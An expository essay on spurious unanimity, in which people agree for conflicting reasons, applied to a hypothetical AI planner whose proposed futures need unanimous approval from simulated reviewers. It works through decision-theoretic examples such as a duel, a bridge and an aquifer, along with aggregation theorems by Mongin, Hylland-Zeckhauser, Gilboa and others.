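# Spurious unanimity when simulated evaluators approve a future for conflicting reasons

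## A planner, a proposed future and a panel that must agree

Spurious unanimity occurs when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. The term comes from the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin, whose *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) began as a conference paper in 1997. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest because they expect that way of life to survive and become a little more convenient. Mongin argues that their agreement does not by itself give an international body that funds bridges any reason to build this one.

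The same thing might happen to an AI system's proposals. Suppose one system, the planner, proposes futures and seeks approval for them from a panel of simulated people, the reviewers. A future goes ahead only if every reviewer votes for it. A reviewer may represent a person as she is now, or a later or better-informed version of her. The arrangement is hypothetical, but most of its parts have already been proposed.

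### Why separate the planner from the judges, and why simulate the judges

Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, argues against building a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. In his "open agency" model, generative models produce many different plans, independent critics help to select among them, and other systems carry out the selected plan in small steps. Very capable models could fill any or all of these roles. David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad, gave a more detailed design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. In his design, AI services help people to model the world and state what they want from it. A solver then works out what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks a bargain that can't be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off. Finally, the stakeholders review the bargain, by weighted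 majority or by some rule that a weighted majority prefers. A note of March 2024 calls the draft largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI, which he still counts as an open agency architecture. In both designs, the planning system cannot approve its own work, but it still has considerable influence over what the judges see.

Neither design calls for simulated people. The case for them is mostly practical. Nobody has lived through a proposed future, and a planner may produce far more proposals than real people could read. Some proposals will also involve technical or confidential matters. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) include these among their reasons for letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. A more ambitious idea is to ask what people would want if they knew more or had thought for longer. *A problem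 shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post, discusses AI systems that would decide what to do based on the wishes of billions of such "extrapolated" humans.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 1,000 deliberations in which language models played both the represented people and their agents. The task was to write rules for swarms of AI agents. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round, because the agents already agreed and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the text. Anthis and colleagues had to change the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority means less for another, to get lasting disagreement. They did not examine whether the agents had agreed for the same reasons, and they do not claim that their simulated people accurately predict human behaviour. Still, the result suggests that simulated people can agree very easily,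 at least when the wording is unconstrained and nobody visibly loses.

Requiring a unanimous vote seems like the cautious way to run such a panel. A majority can outvote the people a plan would hurt, as it could in davidad's review, whereas a unanimity rule gives each reviewer a veto. The rule will obviously block good plans that somebody objects to, but it is much less obvious how a bad plan could pass.

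### One reviewer and one calculation

To see how it could, one has to say what a reviewer does when she approves. Decision theory has a standard account of this, which goes back to Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and which Mongin uses too. It needs four ideas:

- A *state* is one complete way the facts might be that nobody on the panel knows for certain.
- A *plan* is a proposed future, described by the outcome it would bring in each state. (Decision theorists call it an "act".)
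- A *belief* is the set of probabilities that a reviewer gives to the states. They add up to 1.
- A *value* is the number that a reviewer gives to an outcome, on a scale that puts the present course at 0.

The *expected value* of a plan *a* for reviewer *i* is then the sum, over all states *s*, of her probability for the state times her value for the outcome in that state:

EVᵢ(a) = Σ Pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(a(s))

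She approves if the sum is above 0, that is, if she expects the plan to do better than the present course.

Take an invented case. The planner proposes to merge the governments of two regions, a northern and a southern one. Only two states matter: either northerners will hold the majority in the joint assembly, or southerners will. One reviewer, a northerner, gives the merger a value of +1 if the north holds the majority and −5 if the south does. She thinks a northern majority 85 percent likely. Her expected value is

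0.85 × (+1) + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.85 − 0.75 = +0.10

and so she approves. The numbers come from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, who use them for two gentlemen about to fight a duel.

Her approval is narrow. She breaks even at a probability of five sixths, or about 0.833, so a drop in confidence of less than two percentage points would change her vote, even if her values stayed the same. At 0.80 her expected value is already −0.20. She still minds a southern majority five times as much as she welcomes a northern one, but she approves because she thinks a southern majority probably won't happen.

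For simplicity, the example treats the present course as equally good in both states, which is seldom true in practice. The unit of value is also arbitrary, because multiplying all her values by ten would not change her vote. Her −5 and another reviewer's −5 therefore can't be treated as the same amount of harm without an added assumption about how to compare people.

### The ex ante Pareto principle

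When every reviewer makes such a calculation and gets a positive number, the *ex ante Pareto principle* applies. It holds that the group should prefer whatever everyone prefers before the uncertainty is resolved ("ex ante" means beforehand). *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes the principle as widely accepted in economics and in social choice theory, the study of how to derive collective preferences from individual ones. The principle also has a place in AI alignment. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which is critical of the approach, the technical argument for having AI systems combine many people's preferences rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi and takes as a minimal requirement that if all humans prefer one prospect to another, the system should too.

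The ex ante Pareto principle is stronger than a veto rule. A veto rule stops a plan if anyone objects. The principle adds that if everyone prefers the plan, the group has reason to prefer it. A designer could want the veto and doubt the principle, but a panel that starts a plan when all its members approve relies on both.

Mongin thinks the principle gets much of its appeal from being confused with similar ideas. One is democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens unanimously decide should happen. But votes don't always reflect preferences, since a voter may vote tactically for the candidate she likes least. Another is the idea that a change that improves everybody's life is good. But people sometimes prefer what is worse for them, and Mongin gives the example of a smoker who prefers to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him on the whole. The reviewers here vote sincerely,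 so tactical voting is not a concern. What a reviewer prefers may still differ from what would be good for her, and a mistaken belief is enough to cause the difference.

### Three meanings of "better informed"

The natural reply is that the reviewers should be better informed before anyone counts their votes. Informing them better can mean any of at least three operations, which can lead to different verdicts on the same plan.

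*Averaging beliefs*, which statisticians call linear pooling, means replacing each reviewer's probabilities with a weighted average of everybody's. If a second reviewer thinks a northern majority is 55 percent likely, the equal-weight average is 0.70. At that probability, the merger is worth 0.70 − 1.50 = −0.80 to the northerner, so she would now vote no. Her vote changes even though nobody has learned anything about the assembly, because averaging is a compromise between opinions regardless of what they are based on.

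*Pooling evidence* means combining everything the reviewers separately know and using it to update one belief. The result can differ greatly from an average of their beliefs, as an example from Mongin shows. An urn contains black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten (Mongin specifies only that white balls are rare). Two people who know the proportions each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, that is, zero or two. Suppose both drew white. Each reasons that the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, and so gives "even" a probability of 0.10. Any average of their two estimates is also 0.10. But anyone who knows about both draws knows that the total is two, and gives "even" a probability of 1. Pooling evidence can therefore produce a probability well outside the range of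 the individual beliefs, which averaging can never do.

*Being fully informed* means knowing which state is the actual one. Pooling happens to achieve this in the urn, but usually it will not. The two regions' reviewers could share every census and poll and still be unsure who will win the assembly. A fully informed reviewer has no use for probabilities, because the northerner would know whether the merger is worth +1 or −5 to them. Even this knowledge depends on how finely somebody has described the states, since a northern majority could govern well or badly. Mongin reports a similar criticism, that outcomes are never really final and always contain further uncertainty, and finds it powerful.

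Which of the three is the right standard is disputed. Gilboa and colleagues prove a theorem that favours averaging. They restrict the Pareto principle to cases where everyone is indifferent between plans and agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. A group that maximises expected value satisfies this weaker principle exactly when its belief is a weighted sum of its members' beliefs and its values are a weighted sum of their values. Mongin takes the urn example as a reason to doubt that averaging is rational at all. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the urn example depends on private evidence and the theorem does not address where beliefs come from. But a critic of the planner who says that the reviewers "would reject this if they knew better" needs to explain which kind of knowing better she means.

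### The question, and where the answers come from

Can a planner win every vote for a future that the reviewers would reject on averaged beliefs, on pooled evidence, and with full information?

A fully informed panel can reject a plan in two senses. If everyone has a veto, one fully informed objector is enough to block it. A stronger failure would be a plan that every fully informed reviewer votes against. There is a limit to how bad an approved plan can be, because a weighted average of negative numbers is negative, so no reviewer approves a plan that she values below 0 in every state. Each reviewer must see something to gain in some state she thinks possible, though that state can differ between reviewers and need not be the actual one.

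The relevant results come from economics and philosophy, and they concern citizens, duellists or experts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds spurious unanimity even among people who share the same range of admissible probabilities. Nobody seems to have published an application of these results to panels of simulated people, so conclusions about such panels are inferences from theorems about other groups.

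Research on groups of AI systems mostly concerns a different problem, in which systems agree because they are alike. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "false consensus" for agents that reinforce one another in a shared mistake, and attributes it to common underlying models and conformity. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines unanimous votes among the sampled answers of medical language models. It predicts that the stated rationales will diverge when the vote rests on a shared error, because there is no real mechanism for them all to cite. That is closer to Mongin's subject, but in his cases each person has a coherent reason, and the problem is that these reasons contradict each other.

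In the closest work in AI research, Critch and Russell (2017) treat this kind of agreement as something to aim for. In *Servant of Many Masters*, they ask what a machine serving several people with different beliefs must do if no other policy is to be better for one of them without being worse for another, each judging by her own beliefs. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. A policy of giving Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each of them, compared with 20 for an even split. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

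Averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs, which Critch and Russell do not do, gives each colour a probability of one half. The bet is then worth 15 to each of them, and both would rather split the cake. Once the robot has seen the cake, one of them gets nothing. Critch and Russell count the bet as an attraction of shared machines. This is reasonable because they assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response, so both know that they are betting. A reviewer who sees the plan but not the other panel members' reasons for approving it may not know that she has made a bet.

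## How opposed beliefs and opposed values add up to a shared approval

The northern reviewer approved the merger of the two regions because she thought the outcome she dreaded was unlikely. Suppose a southerner joins her on the panel. He rates a southern majority +1 and a northern majority −5, and he is as sure of a southern majority as she is of a northern one. He approves too, so the vote is unanimous, although each expects an assembly the other would hate.

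### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each values his own victory at +1, no duel at 0 and the other's victory, which would kill him, at −5. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so each expects at least +0.10 from the duel and prefers to fight.

Two men cannot both be 85 percent likely to win the same duel. If they agreed that the first man would win with probability *p*, he would expect *p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 5, and the second man would expect (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p*. If *p* were one half, each would expect −2. The first man wants the duel only if *p* is above five sixths, and the second only if it is below one sixth, so no shared belief would make both want to fight.

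If both men knew that the first would win, the second would back down, but the first would still expect +1 and want to fight. A veto would stop the duel, but fully informed reviewers would not all vote against it.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the men's unanimity to justify the duel, because their disagreements over outcomes and probabilities have merely cancelled out. They do not argue against the duel itself. They compare it to a 1968 example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a panel of experts judges how desirable the outcomes are and how plausible the scenarios are. Every expert may prefer one option even though the other scores higher on the experts' average values and average probabilities. Raiffa thought the averages gave the correct answer. The duel fails his test because its average value is −2 whoever wins.

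### A future that may transform a community or barely touch it

The duellists' interests are exactly opposed, which is unusual. Mongin's example of a bridge to a neighbouring country is closer to ordinary politics. Some people support the bridge because they want the old way of life to end and expect it to bring in many products, people and techniques. Others want to keep the old way of life, and support the bridge because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen. An international organisation would pay for the bridge, so cost does not divide them.

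Mongin tells the story without numbers. To see how the votes come out, take a proposed future that will either transform a community or barely touch it, with values and beliefs invented for the purpose. The modernisers give transformation +3 and the barely touched community −0.2, since they would have the disruption without the progress. They think transformation 90 percent likely. The traditionalists give transformation −3 and the barely touched community +1, and they think transformation only 10 percent likely. The two camps expect

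modernisers: 0.9 × (+3) + 0.1 × (−0.2) = +2.68

traditionalists: 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × (+1) = +0.60

and everyone approves. The table compares this plan with the duel.

| Who votes | On their own belief | On a shared belief of one half | If the first man wins, or the community is transformed | If the second man wins, or the community is barely touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First duellist | +0.10 | −2 | +1 | −5 |
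| Second duellist | +0.10 | −2 | −5 | +1 |
| Modernisers | +2.68 | +1.40 | +3 | −0.2 |
| Traditionalists | +0.60 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

If everyone thought transformation 50 percent likely, the average when the two camps are weighted equally, the traditionalists would vote no. Unlike the duel, however, the bridge would still win unanimous approval under some shared beliefs. The modernisers approve if they think transformation more than 6.25 percent likely, and the traditionalists approve if they think it less than 25 percent likely. If everyone thought it 15 percent likely, the modernisers would expect +0.28 and the traditionalists +0.40, so both would approve. If the average instead weights each person equally and the modernisers are fewer than about 19 percent of the community, the averaged belief falls below 25 percent and both camps still approve.

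The original vote is still spurious in Mongin's sense, because the camps disagree both about what will happen and about whether it would be welcome. That doesn't make the plan bad. Assuming the two camps' values are comparable and the camps count equally, the values add up to 0 if the community is transformed and +0.8 if it is barely touched, so the plan never scores below the present course. The duel, by contrast, totals −4 in both states.

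Full information would also end the unanimity here. One camp loses in each state, so a fully informed panel in which each camp had a veto would block the plan in both states, even though the modernisers would lose only 0.2 in one of them. Failing to win every fully informed vote is weak evidence against a plan, because most policies that help anybody would also fail.

### Approving a procedure

People can also agree on a procedure because each side expects to win under it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a group choosing a voting rule for a proposed amendment. Some members want the amendment and others oppose it, but each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view, so both support a two-thirds rule.

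At least one camp must be wrong. The mistake is more dangerous for the supporters, because the opponents can block the amendment with only slightly more than a third of the votes. If 60 percent of voters want the amendment, the supporters have accepted a rule under which they lose a vote they would have won under a simple majority.

Nakada and colleagues study voting rules for people, but the pattern should also apply to proposed futures. If a plan leaves its most contested question to a later vote, a court or a market, each reviewer could approve it expecting the answer to suit her. Such a plan may look moderate because it doesn't impose anything on anyone yet. The reviewers' beliefs would still conflict, but about what other people want rather than about the economy or the climate.

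### A recipe with two outcomes and one event

Mongin reduces these stories to a general construction. Two people rank two outcomes, *c* and *c′*, in opposite ways: the first prefers *c* and the second prefers *c′*. They also disagree about an event *E*, which the first thinks more likely than not and the second thinks less likely than not. Plan *a* brings *c* if *E* happens and *c′* if it does not. Plan *b* does the reverse. For each person *i*, the difference between the plans simplifies to

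EVᵢ(a) − EVᵢ(b) = (2Pᵢ(E) − 1) × (uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′))

Both factors are positive for the first person and negative for the second. The product is positive in either case, so both people prefer *a*.

Critch and Russell's cake example has this structure. Let *E* be the event that the cake is red, *c* the outcome in which Alice gets all of it, and *c′* the outcome in which Bob does. Alice's difference is 0.8 × 30 = 24, and Bob's is (−0.8) × (−30) = 24.

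Strength of feeling does not change the direction of these preferences, because *b* is the mirror image of *a*, but it does matter when the alternative is a fixed present course. If the duellists had assigned death a value of −6 instead of −5, each would have had an expected value of −0.05 from the duel and stayed at home.

Mongin shows that any difference between the two people's beliefs is enough for the recipe, even if their probabilities fall on the same side of one half. This is because Savage's axioms imply that any event with a positive probability can be divided into parts of any chosen proportion.

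In an invented example, one reviewer thinks a drought 30 percent likely and another 28 percent, so both expect no drought. Let *E* be the event that there is a drought, or that there is none and a fair ten-sided die shows 1, 2 or 3. The first reviewer's probability for *E* is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the second's is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496. These probabilities are on opposite sides of one half, so any two outcomes that the reviewers rank oppositely will complete the recipe. Both reviewers prefer plan *a* only very slightly, by 2 percent and 0.8 percent of the difference that each sees between the two outcomes, but their yes votes count as much as those of reviewers with strong preferences.

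Mongin concludes that Savage's framework contains infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity. He suspects that the same is true of other theories of rational choice that treat beliefs and desires as separate reasons for acting, but he does not investigate this. His claim is about conceivable plans, and Savage's framework allows a plan to attach any outcome to any state, including outcomes that depend on droughts and dice. A panel judging a dozen ordinary proposals may never see such a plan, so the theorem does not show how often real votes are spurious.

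### Why the agreement does not bind an observer

Mongin contrasts spurious unanimity with genuine unanimity, in which people agree for the same reasons. Under uncertainty, he counts as reasons the probabilities people give to events and the values they give to outcomes. He assumes that people are reflective and can defend their preferences. Spurious unanimity arises from how their reasons differ across the group, so it can occur even when everyone is rational.

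His argument is about an observer, such as the organisation that would pay for the bridge, who has to form a preference on the group's behalf. It has three premises. The observer must have reasons for ranking one option above another. People's preferences are not in themselves such reasons. And the observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them.

That leaves only the people's reasons, which conflict when unanimity is spurious. The observer would need a principle of arbitration to choose between them, and she is not allowed to use one. The unanimous vote therefore does not oblige her to favour or oppose the bridge.

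The premise that preferences are not themselves reasons is probably the most controversial. A liberal could reply that the duellists' consent is a reason to let them fight, whatever they believe about their chances. On Mongin's distinctions, this reply appeals to people's right to decide for themselves, which is a different principle from Pareto. Consent might give an AI planner permission to go ahead, but that permission is not evidence that the future it proposes is good.

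One could also object to how Mongin decides whether people share a reason. Both camps might say that they want the bridge because it will make life in the country better, which would make their reason the same. Mongin accepts that other accounts of reasons may turn some cases into genuine agreement, but he answers that the standard here is expected-value theory, in which only probabilities and values count as reasons. This seems right for the bridge, where "better" means the end of the old way of life to one camp and its survival to the other. But the standard should not be too strict. If two reviewers approve a vaccine programme, one 90 percent sure that it will work and the other 80 percent sure, their agreement is not spurious in any interesting sense. Mongin's tentative repair of the Pareto principle requires only that people rank events and outcomes in the same order, not that they assign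 them the same probabilities and values.

The restriction on what the observer may add doesn't suit an AI planner well, because the planner would presumably have its own forecast of whether the community will be transformed. That forecast might give it a good reason to build the bridge, but it would have to defend the forecast rather than rely on the vote alone.

### What it costs to follow every unanimous preference

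A group could ignore Mongin's argument and adopt the ex ante Pareto principle. Several theorems, most of them older than his argument, show what the group would then have to give up, and they do not depend on any view about what counts as a reason.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could decide as a rational individual does, with one belief and one set of values. They assumed that the group's belief depends only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members share and never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another. They proved that only a dictatorial way of forming the group's belief, in which the group takes its probabilities from one member, meets these conditions.

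That result concerns general procedures for combining opinions. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considers a single group with a given set of preferences and still derives dictatorship, provided that the members differ enough. A stronger form of the Pareto principle adds that if some members strictly prefer a plan and the rest are indifferent, the group must strictly prefer it too. When members differ this much, no group preference that follows Savage's axioms can satisfy the stronger form, even if it matches a dictator's.

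*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, a later work by Mongin, gives the two-person version. In its example, an insurer doesn't know how to elicit experts' probabilities, so it asks only which specifications of a new policy they prefer. A planner that collects only votes is in much the same position. If the two experts have different beliefs, and neither one's values are a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's, an insurer who follows their unanimous preferences must adopt both the beliefs and the values of one of them.

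The proof is short in outline. Set every value so that the present course is 0. By a version of Harsanyi's theorem, a group that respects unanimous preferences must rank plans by a weighted sum of the two members' expected values, with weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ that are not negative. Now take a plan that brings outcome *x* in state *s* and keeps the present course in every other state. The group's expected value can equal the weighted sum only if

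P₀(s) × u₀(x) = a₁ × P₁(s) × u₁(x) + a₂ × P₂(s) × u₂(x)

for every state and every outcome, where P₀ and u₀ are the group's own belief and values.

On the left, probability and value are separate factors, so the group compares outcomes the same way in every state. On the right, the mixture of the two people's values changes from state to state, because each person's values count for more in the states she thinks likely. If both weights are positive, the mixture stays the same only if the ratio P₁(s)/P₂(s) is the same in every state. Since each person's probabilities add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, so the two people assign the same probabilities. If they don't, one of the weights has to be 0.

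Harsanyi's original theorem avoids this result because he assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. That assumption limits how far the theorem can support using AI systems to combine many people's preferences.

The duel shows what dictatorship means in practice. Both men want to fight, so a group that follows unanimous preferences must favour the duel. If the group's probability that the first man wins is between one sixth and five sixths, the duel has negative expected value for both men, and no positive weights on their values can make the group favour it. The group must therefore lean strongly towards one man's view of who will win. If it adopts the first man's belief of 0.85, the duel is worth +0.10 by his values and 0.15 − 4.25 = −4.10 by the second man's. The group then favours the duel only if it weighs the first man's values more than 41 times as heavily as the second's.

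Other plans require a higher ratio. Suppose the winner would be wounded, and each man therefore values victory at only +0.9. Each then expects +0.015 and still wants to fight, but the group would need to weigh the first man's values more than 274 times as heavily as the second's. As the value of victory falls towards the break-even point of about 0.882, the required ratio grows without limit. Only a weight of 0 for the second man satisfies the principle for every plan of this kind.

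Mongin also considers avoiding the contradiction by letting the group's value for an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. This works because the group can then add up everyone's expected values, each calculated on that person's own belief. For the duel, the total is +0.20. It is positive because, in the state where the second man dies, the group counts his death at only 15 percent of its weight, since he thought it unlikely, and counts the first man's victory at 85 percent. People's overconfidence reduces the importance of the harm that comes to them. Mongin's own objection is that such a group no longer has a definite belief, so it is hardly a rational agent in the intended sense. When he adds enough structure to recover a belief, dictatorship returns over parts of the state space, though under stronger technical assumptions.

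The theorems might not apply to a very large simulated panel. Mongin's general results require that no member's belief, or no member's values, be a weighted combination of the others'. A panel of thousands cannot meet this condition if the planner describes futures by a few states and outcomes, and Mongin notes that other solutions may exist when the condition fails. Still, two members are enough to create the conflict in the duel, and a larger panel may well contain such a pair.

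The group must either stop deciding as a rational individual would or give up the Pareto principle, which requires it to follow every unanimous preference. Mongin reports that most writers would rather give up the Pareto principle. He points out that they still have to explain why a group should be rational in the way a person is. His own argument from conflicting reasons does not need that explanation. Gilboa and colleagues worry that if people's preferences could not be combined, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the whole of society.

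They conclude that the Pareto principle is too broad, and versions restricted to some kinds of agreement avoid the impossibility. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that under a minimal Pareto condition a group can even revise its beliefs as a rational individual would. Besides meeting a continuity requirement, the group must average its members' values but combine their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying weighted probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With equal weights, this also gives a belief of one half for the duel, so the group would not fight.

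### Reviewers who are unsure of their own probabilities

All these results assume that everyone assigns exact probabilities. A simulated reviewer could instead report a range, such as 20 to 80 percent, and one might hope that people who use ranges would conflict less.

Imprecise beliefs partly prevent spurious unanimity. In a standard model of such beliefs, a reviewer prefers a plan only if it does better than the alternative under every probability in her range. If it does better under some and worse under others, she gives no verdict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* reports that Danan and colleagues proved in 2016 that, in this model, a group can follow unanimous preferences and give everyone some weight as long as the members' ranges share at least one belief. Each reviewer's approval must hold for every belief in her range, including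 any they all share, so a single shared belief supports every approval. The duel could never pass such a panel, because no single belief would lead both duelists to approve it.

The same paper finds that this protection is fragile. It considers people who think some probabilities more plausible than others. Such a person tolerates a plan that does slightly worse on a belief she finds implausible, and she tolerates a larger shortfall the less plausible she finds the belief. Unanimous approval then no longer guarantees that there is a single belief on which everyone gains. The paper proves that the group must ignore somebody unless there is a belief that everyone considers the most plausible. Overlapping ranges are not enough, so if one reviewer finds 50 percent most plausible and another finds 51 percent most plausible, the group must still ignore somebody, however similar the two are otherwise.

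*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* considers people who withhold judgment. In its example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which both value at 0. The reform is worth +30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state of the world, and −70 to Ann and +30 to Bob in the other. Both find it plausible that the probability of the state that favours Ann is anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. The reform has positive expected value for Ann only if that probability is above 70 percent, and for Bob only if it is below 30 percent.

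Neither Ann nor Bob can conclude that the reform is better, so the ordinary Pareto principle does not apply. But neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good. They have the same range of beliefs but opposite reasons for withholding this second judgment. Ann withholds it because of the probabilities near 80 percent, and Bob because of those near 20 percent.

The paper then considers a group that must withhold a judgment whenever all its members do. It proves that such a group can give weight to more than one person's values only if those people share a single exact probability, not just a range of probabilities.

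This matters for panels that treat silence as approval, although the paper does not discuss simulated panels. A designer might let a plan go ahead unless some reviewer says that the present course is at least as good. Ann and Bob would both stay silent, and the reform would pass. But their values average −20 in either state, so no improvement in anyone's forecasts would make the reform better than the status quo by that measure.

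## How divided evidence makes everyone approve what nobody would keep

The duellists wanted different outcomes, and so did the two camps who voted for the bridge. People who want the same thing can also agree for conflicting reasons if each holds a different part of the evidence. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) calls this *complementary ignorance*. The people agree only because each lacks information that another has.

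### Two surveys of one aquifer

Suppose the planner proposes a new town that will draw its water from an aquifer. Either a river refills the aquifer, or snowmelt does, or nothing does. Every reviewer values the town at +1 if either source refills the aquifer and at −4 if neither does, because the residents would eventually have to abandon their homes. The reviewers also have a *common prior*, a shared starting belief that each of them updates on evidence, with a probability of 0.45 for the river, 0.45 for snowmelt and 0.10 for neither. Under this prior, the town's expected value is 0.90 − 0.40 = +0.50.

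In fact, nothing refills the aquifer. Reviewer A has read a survey that rules out snowmelt, and reviewer B has read one that rules out the river. Each drops the excluded state and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A now gives the river a probability of 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and a dry aquifer 0.10/0.55 = 0.18, so she expects 0.82 − 0.73 = +0.09. B does the same calculation with snowmelt in place of the river, and both approve.

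| Belief | River | Snowmelt | Neither | Expected value of the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.50 |
| Reviewer A | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | +0.09 |
| Reviewer B | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | +0.09 |
| Averaged beliefs | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | +0.09 |
| Pooled evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

A is counting on the river, which B knows does not reach the aquifer, and B is counting on snowmelt, which A has ruled out. Neither has reasoned badly. Each survey lowered its reader's estimate from +0.50 to +0.09, which was not enough to change a vote. If the two compared surveys, they would reject the town, although discussion does not always work so well.

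If someone asked the reviewers only how likely the aquifer was to run dry, both would say 18 percent. Their agreement would be reassuring, because matching estimates from two independent readers look like confirmation.

A larger panel can make the problem worse, because dividing the evidence more finely changes each reviewer's estimate less. Suppose that the aquifer has ten possible sources instead of two, each with a prior probability of 0.09, and that each of ten reviewers has read a survey ruling out a different one. Each reviewer gives a dry aquifer a probability of only 0.10/0.91 = 0.11 and expects +0.45, hardly less than she expected before reading the survey, even though the ten surveys together prove that the aquifer is dry.

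### Why averaging cannot overturn this kind of agreement

Averaging the duellists' beliefs was enough to show that the duel was a bad idea, but it does nothing to the town. The reason is that expected value is linear in probability. If all reviewers share the values *u*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, the expected value of a plan on the averaged belief is

Σₛ (Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(s)) × u(a(s)) = Σᵢ wᵢ × EVᵢ(a)

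The right-hand side is a weighted average of the expected values the reviewers calculated. If they all approve, those numbers are all positive, and so is their average. Averaging therefore cannot overturn unanimous approval among reviewers with the same values, whatever the weights or the number of reviewers.

The duel was different because the men's values differed. Under the averaged belief, half of the first man's estimate comes from applying the second man's belief to the first man's values, which gives −4.10. Neither man had calculated that number before, because the second man had applied his belief only to his own values. The aquifer example has no such term because A and B have the same values.

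Pooling evidence can overturn the vote because it multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Suppose that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each state, so that anyone who knew the state could not use one survey to predict the other. The pooled probability of a state *s* is then proportional to

P_A(s) × P_B(s) / P₀(s)

where P₀ is the common prior. The division is necessary because both reviewers' beliefs already include the prior, which would otherwise count twice. If either reviewer gives a state a probability of 0, so does the pooled belief.

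The result also holds when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that each survey always reports "no water from this source" when there is none, but also reports it by mistake one time in ten when there is some. A and B then each give a dry aquifer a probability of 0.17 and the town an expected value of +0.16. Averaging their beliefs also gives +0.16. On the pooled evidence, the probability of a dry aquifer is 0.10/0.19 = 0.53 and the town's expected value is −1.63. Both reviewers would reject the town if they pooled their evidence, even though the aquifer would still have nearly an even chance of refilling.

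Geometric averaging, the rule that Dietrich's theorem supports, comes closer to the right answer. In the original example it gives a dry aquifer a probability of 1, because it also multiplies the reviewers' probabilities. But with equal weights it first takes the square root of each probability, which in effect counts each survey at half its strength. If the surveys err one time in four, the town's value is +0.09 under geometric averaging but −0.54 on the pooled evidence. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, accept that geometric averaging fits Bayesian updating better than ordinary averaging does. But they argue that different ways of combining beliefs suit different situations, and that a theorem about whose welfare counts should not also settle what a group ought to believe.

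### The joker and the objections to it

Mongin and Pivato use a pack of cards with one joker to argue against averaging. Alice and Bob can bet together either that a card drawn at random belongs to a suit or that it is the joker, and they will split any winnings equally. At first, both give a red card a probability of 0.49, a black card 0.49 and the joker 0.02, so both prefer to bet on a suit. Alice then learns in private that the card is not black, and Bob learns in private that it is not red. Each now gives a suit card a probability of 0.96 and the joker 0.04, so both still want to bet on a suit. But the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker, and the bet they both want will lose.

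Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, so the restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa and colleagues applies to them and requires the group to make the losing bet. The town also passes under this principle, and it passes any test that requires only that there be one belief under which everybody gains, because A's own belief is one.

A defender of averaging could say that Mongin and Pivato apply it too late. The group should average the beliefs Alice and Bob held before they learned anything, work out from their later beliefs what each has learned, and then update the average on that information. This procedure gives the joker a probability of 1. Mongin and Pivato reply that an observer could reach the same conclusion from the later beliefs alone, so the averaging contributes nothing.

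One might also object that averaging was only meant for priors, not for beliefs based on private information. They answer that the line between the two is partly a convention, because what counts as a prior in one context is the result of earlier learning in another. They think it more useful to ask whether an observer can infer the information behind someone's belief. In the card game an observer can, because Alice gives black cards a probability of 0.

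This reply seems right for simulated reviewers. A simulated hydrologist and a simulated farmer are unlikely to start from beliefs untouched by experience, and it would be hard to separate what each had learned from what each had assumed. In simple cases, an observer can still work backwards from beliefs to evidence. Pivato and Tchouante observe that private information of this kind can be seen in people's full beliefs, because each person has ruled out particular states. In the aquifer example, the conflict is visible in the complete list of probabilities, but not in a yes or no vote or the single figure of 18 percent. If the surveys can err, an observer would also need to know the prior and whether the surveys are independent.

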